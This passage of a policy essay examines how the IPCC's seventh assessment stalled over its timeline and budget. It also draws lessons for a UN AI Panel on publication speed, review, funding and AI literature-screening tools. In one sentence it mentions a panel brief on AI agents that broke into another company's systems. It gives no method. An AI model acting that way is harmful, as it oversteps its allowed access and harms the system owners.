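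The IPCC's protocol would exclude this complaint as a difference of opinion. Most published criticism of the UN AI Panel is of this kind, including Tucker and colleagues' objections to its emphasis. A panel with only an error procedure would reject all such criticism and might seem not to be listening. It could instead send these complaints to the next report's writers and publish their answer. Here, the writers could meet most of the objection by adding one sentence to the definition, saying that people choose a system's data, its objectives and where to use it.

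## Keeping to a schedule, a budget and a broad membership

Procedures for writing, approving and correcting a report are useful only if the report is published. The IPCC's member governments began their seventh assessment in July 2023. Since January 2024 they have held six sessions, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa, without agreeing when to publish its three main volumes. In October 2026 they also failed to agree on a budget, and for seven weeks nobody knew how much of the IPCC's work would have to stop at the end of the year.

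### The missing dates

In earlier cycles governments routinely adopted the timetable that the scientists recommended, as Øvrebø (2026) notes in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*. They took between seven months and just under two years to do so, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. This time they still have no timetable after three years and five months.

They disagree about the global stocktake, which reviews the world's progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. Countries are supposed to use its results when they set their next emissions targets. The second stocktake began collecting information in November 2026. Its technical phase runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and its political phase ends at COP33, the UN climate conference in November 2028.

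A working session in Addis Ababa reduced seven proposed timetables to four. Bomzan (2026) lists them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, a campaign group that observes the talks.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
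| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Option 1 comes from the scientists who co-chair the working groups, and option 3 from submissions by India and Saudi Arabia. The four options' dates for the physical science volume are within a month of each other, so governments are arguing about the other two volumes, on adaptation and on cutting emissions. None of the options would deliver those two before the technical phase ends. The dispute is over whether governments will have their findings during the final negotiations.

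### The case for 2028 and the case for more time

A majority of governments, including many developed countries, the Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries, want all three volumes in 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). They point out that the Paris Agreement commits countries to considering the best available science in the stocktake. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors pushed back at the first stocktake's workshops when governments argued that they themselves had done enough. Hare fears that less reliable sources would fill the gap if the IPCC had nothing new to offer.

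India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most strongly for more time, and China, South Africa and Algeria have also objected to the co-chairs' dates. They say that overlapping reviews are too much for ministries with few staff. Researchers in poorer countries also face more obstacles to publishing, so an early cut-off for new literature would exclude more of their work. India and Russia add that the IPCC has purposes besides the stocktake and should not set its schedule to fit a political calendar. India also says the reports and the stocktake would not stay aligned anyway, because no working group could finish its next report in time for the third stocktake in 2033.

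Luxembourg replied that the proposed timetable was not rushed compared with that of the fifth assessment, the last one before the pandemic. The dates don't support this very well. The fifth assessment took six years from the start of the cycle to the last of its three volumes. Option 1 would take five years and two months, and option 3 six years. But Saint Kitts and Nevis noted that the IPCC is writing fewer special reports than in the sixth assessment, which should leave authors more time for the main volumes.

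Many of the countries with the fewest officials want the earlier dates, which weakens the argument about staff. Option 3 also leaves only three months between the last two volumes, compared with five in option 2, so it would do less to spread out their reviews. Kenya's point about literature is harder to answer, because a paper that comes out after the cut-off cannot influence the assessment, however well the reviews go.

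Some observers suspect that part of the opposition is tactical. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate. Her view seems the fairest, because the coalition is large and its members can want the same delay for different reasons.

### How an agenda item stopped the work

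A few members can hold up a body that works by consensus, as the IPCC's March 2026 session in Bangkok showed. The timeline was not on the draft agenda, because the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had seen no sign that governments would compromise. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), Skea proposed starting on other business while governments discussed the timeline informally, but India and Saudi Arabia replied that the meeting could not take up anything else until it had approved the agenda. By the afternoon the others had given way and added the item.

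Many small island states had not attended because they did not expect the subject to come up, and some delegations that did attend had no authority to negotiate on it. The meeting therefore turned to how governments might prepare a decision for October. Skea suggested that the secretariat write an options paper, but India, Saudi Arabia and Russia preferred a task group of governments. On the last day, at least 11 countries rejected a draft that included the task group, and at least 16 rejected one without it. Skea closed the item without a decision.

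Governments also failed to approve the minutes of their previous three sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to name the countries that spoke. Saudi Arabia opposed giving the number of speakers on each side, and India said the number did not matter in a body that works by consensus. Canada complained that the meeting had heard "basically nothing" about the IPCC's scientific work.

A government that withholds its agreement on a summary can usually do no worse than get a passage removed. Withholding agreement on a procedural item can be much more powerful, because some items have to pass before anything else can happen. The 2027 budget was such an item. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks, Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. Several countries objected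 to budget proposals because, starting in 2027, the rival timetables schedule author meetings and reviews at different times, so any detailed budget favours one of them.

The week in Addis Ababa ended on 16 October when Skea suspended the session, which he called a "profound disappointment". In *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, Varadhan (2026) warned that countries might have to decide their next steps without a consensus on questions such as how far warming can be reversed. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) gives a fuller account of the meeting.

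### The partial budget of December 2026

Governments resumed the session online on 1 December and reached a deal early on 4 December. They approved a partial budget for 2027 and put off talks on the timeline until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Skea described the budget as a "severe compromise".

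Skea had said in April that the IPCC could publish everything by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. The authors have kept working towards 2028, so they may still be ready. But if Skea was right, putting off the decision will probably give some governments the extra time they wanted without their having persuaded anyone.

### Money and the American withdrawal

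Besides the December crisis over permission to spend, the IPCC is running out of money. Its trust fund held 17.8 million Swiss francs at the start of 2025. By the end of that June, it had received 1.2 million francs for the year and spent 2.9 million, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025). In Bangkok, the secretariat projected that the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, the year in which most governments want the reports. Sweden and South Korea promised to give more. By the UN climate meetings in Bonn a few months later, the IPCC had received only 19% of its approved budget for 2026, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

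The United States, the IPCC's largest donor, has stopped paying. It has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988, more than 53 million francs and over four times as much as the European Union. It made no payment in the first half of 2025, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave the IPCC. If the American share had stayed at 30%, the other donors would have to give about 43% more to replace it. They made up for an American cut in 2017, but the United States later resumed its payments, and the IPCC cannot count on it to do so again.

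The effect on American participation has been more mixed. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that the American government barred ten support staff of Working Group III from IPCC work in February 2025. The group's American co-chair, Kate Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, was also due to miss that month's session in Hangzhou, but she presented the group's progress in Bangkok a year later. About 50 Americans still serve as authors and reviewers, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Scientists volunteer as individuals, so a country's experts do not automatically leave the IPCC when its government does.

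American climate models do not depend on IPCC membership, but they would be at risk if the American government stopped funding the laboratories that run them. Such a cut would harm the IPCC's evidence more than the American withdrawal from the IPCC, because other countries can replace a trust fund contribution much faster than they can replace a modelling team.

### Who can attend

An online session costs far less than flying delegates to another continent, but it can also exclude people. Before the December talks, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet, time differences and a lack of suitable rooms. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Most African countries were therefore absent when governments settled the budget by consensus, which is supposed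 to require every member's agreement.

Meeting in person doesn't guarantee broad attendance. Only 106 of the 195 member countries attended the Bangkok meeting. The trust fund pays for delegates and scientists from developing countries, so the countries that most need help with travel would be hurt most if it ran out of money.

In Bangkok, France suggested more virtual meetings to save money. Saudi Arabia answered that video calls cannot replace negotiation in person, and that hybrid meetings favour rich countries that can afford to send people to the hall. Belgium wanted each session to be either fully virtual or fully in person, because hybrid meetings save no money. As a compromise, delegates could gather in UN offices in several regions, with no main hall. Chad's delegates, for example, could travel to Addis Ababa or Nairobi, where the connection should work, and nobody would gain an advantage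 by being in the room with the chair. Some delegates would still have to work at night.

### Publishing on AI's timetable

The UN AI Panel has no such dispute over dates, because its annual deadline is fixed and no plenary has to approve its work plan or the briefs it issues in between. The AI Safety Report published two short updates between its first and second editions.

Even a year is a long time in this field. At the doubling time of four to seven months that the UN AI Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete grows over 12 months by a factor of

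2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 at the slower rate, and 2^(12/4) = 8 at the faster one.

If the best system can complete tasks that take a person eight hours when one annual report comes out, the best system will be able to complete tasks that take about 26 to 64 hours when the next report comes out. The evidence in a report is also older than the report. If the cutoff for new results is three months before publication, the report's figure will be 15 months old when the next report replaces it, and the length of task the best system can complete will have grown between four- and thirteenfold.

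Most of an AI assessment's content does not change this fast. A labour ministry can still use last year's findings on young workers, since employment data arrive slowly and are noisy from one quarter to the next. It would be sensible to publish the few fast-changing figures on a dated web page every month or two and keep the annual report for subjects that need more thought, much as CMIP put its most urgent experiments in the Fast Track.

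The panel's brief of September 2026, on the AI agents that broke into another company's systems, is a useful case for judging how much review to give up for speed. Officials received an expert account within weeks, when they could still use it to question developers. But the brief was labelled an "advance unedited version", which on a UN document normally means that editing is unfinished. Readers most need to know whether anyone outside the panel checked the findings, and they can't learn that from the label.

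The panel could have kept most of the speed and given readers more reason to trust the text. For example, it could have sent each brief to five outside specialists for one week, printed their names and main objections, and stated when the final version would appear. One week is much shorter than the eight weeks the IPCC gives its expert reviewers, but it would probably be enough to catch an obvious mistake. The next annual report could then revisit each brief and record which findings had held up.

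Frequent publication overloads small ministries, a problem Kenyan delegates would recognise. A ministry with two people working on AI cannot study an annual report from the UN, another from Bengio's group and a new brief every few months. The panel could help by announcing its publication dates a year ahead and holding online briefings that officials can watch later. In a survey about a briefing held before the IPCC's Sofia session, 96% of respondents wanted more briefings, though holding one in person costs an estimated 530,000 francs.

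### Default budgets and default dates

A rule that the previous year's budget continues until governments agree on a new one would have prevented the December emergency. This would not be ideal in 2027 and 2028, when reviews and approval sessions will raise the IPCC's costs, but the secretariat could at least keep paying for author meetings.

The rule would weaken any government that wants to use the budget as leverage over the timeline. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain asked to consider the budget and the timeline together. The IPCC would presumably have to adopt the rule by consensus, so the governments that stood to lose leverage could block it. Saudi Arabia and India instead want to require consensus for every decision, including procedural ones. The Netherlands opposed this because it would make deciding anything harder.

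A continuing budget is of little use if the money doesn't arrive. The Netherlands suggested setting a guide to what each country should give the IPCC by using the UN's scale of assessments, which divides the UN's costs among its members by ability to pay. This would show which governments were paying less than their share, but contributions would remain voluntary, and the scale assigns the largest share to the United States. Norway asked for the pros and cons of accepting money from donors other than governments. Such donations would spread the risk, but they would also raise the same questions about donor influence that the UN AI Panel already faces.

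Default dates would work similarly. The co-chairs' timetable would take effect unless governments agreed on another by a deadline. This is close to what happened in earlier cycles. India objects that final authority over the timeline belongs to governments, and a default would move some of it to the scientists who draft the timetable.

Governments may find it easier to agree on a permanent rule. Saudi Arabia has asked for fixed timelines, and India for seven-year cycles, which would coincide with the five-yearly stocktake only once every 35 years. According to Bomzan, governments considered three ways of aligning the two in 2017: five-year cycles, ten-year cycles with an update halfway, or seven-year cycles with special reports for each stocktake. The task group on those options also ended in deadlock. It might still be easier to agree on the timing of the eighth assessment than of the seventh,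 since nobody has started writing the eighth.

The UN AI Panel already has an annual deadline but no guaranteed income. If the General Assembly reviews the panel's terms in 2027, it could add a small standing budget for the secretariat and one report a year, and leave donors to pay for the briefs.

### Rolling updates and paid authors

A ten-year assessment with an update after five years would suit chapters that go out of date at different speeds. Authors could revise the sections on energy costs, for example, and leave those on ancient climates alone. In Bangkok, Venezuela worried that shorter cycles would hurt developing countries as the literature grows, and India opposed back-to-back reviews. Both objections would apply to updates if governments had to review and approve each one line by line. The IPCC could avoid much of that work by publishing updates under its authors' names alone,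 but governments might then feel free to ignore them. That drawback matters less for AI assessments, because governments don't approve them anyway.

The IPCC's authors each volunteer hundreds of hours, currently without knowing when they will finish. Someone at a wealthy university can often count this as part of the job, while a lecturer with a heavy teaching load in a poorer country may have to do it at night. Paying authors would widen the pool of candidates and could make it easier to hold them to a schedule.

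The IPCC could hardly afford to pay its authors at present. Paying 200 authors 10,000 francs a year would cost 2 million francs, more than it received in the first half of 2025. Authors might also seem less independent if a few governments paid their fees. A cheaper step would be to pay more chapter scientists, usually early-career researchers who help chapter authors with sources and drafts. More than 1,320 people applied for six of these posts on the special report on cities, so there is no shortage of candidates. For AI assessments, a modest fee would do little to attract experts from companies, where many earn high salaries, but it could help academics take time off from teaching.

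### AI tools for reviewing the literature

The IPCC has itself begun preparing to use AI. At least two of its working groups have an AI officer, and support staff are writing guidance for the cities report's authors. In Bangkok, Iraq supported using AI because it could save a lot of time. Russia insisted that authors should not treat it as an authoritative source, and Belgium, Brazil, India and Kenya asked for guidelines. Governments have not adopted any because they postponed the review of the rules, during which they would do so.

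Using AI to find relevant papers is easier to defend than using it to judge them. Suppose a search returns 200,000 papers, of which 10,000 are relevant. A tool that recognises 95% of the relevant papers, and wrongly selects 5% of the others, would select

0.95 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 190,000 = 19,000 papers.

Authors would have less than a tenth as much to read, but half of it would be irrelevant, and they would miss 500 relevant papers. That may be acceptable if those 500 resemble the relevant papers that the tool keeps. If most of them are in Spanish or Arabic, or come from small journals that the tool handles badly, losing them would worsen the IPCC's existing bias towards the English-speaking world. Authors could check by reading a random sample of the rejected papers in each language. They would need large samples, because only about 3 in every 1,000 rejected papers would be relevant.

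Faster searching could also help with the dispute over the timeline. If a tool cut a month from collecting literature, the IPCC could set the cut-off a month later and include more of the research that Kenya is concerned about. This would not give ministries more time to review drafts, and governments would still have to agree on a date.

People who assess AI have more reason to use such tools, because their literature changes faster, but they also face a conflict of interest. If the UN AI Panel used one company's model to select the evidence about that company's products, readers would reasonably wonder what the model had left out. The panel could run the same search with models from two competing developers and have a person read every paper that only one model selected.
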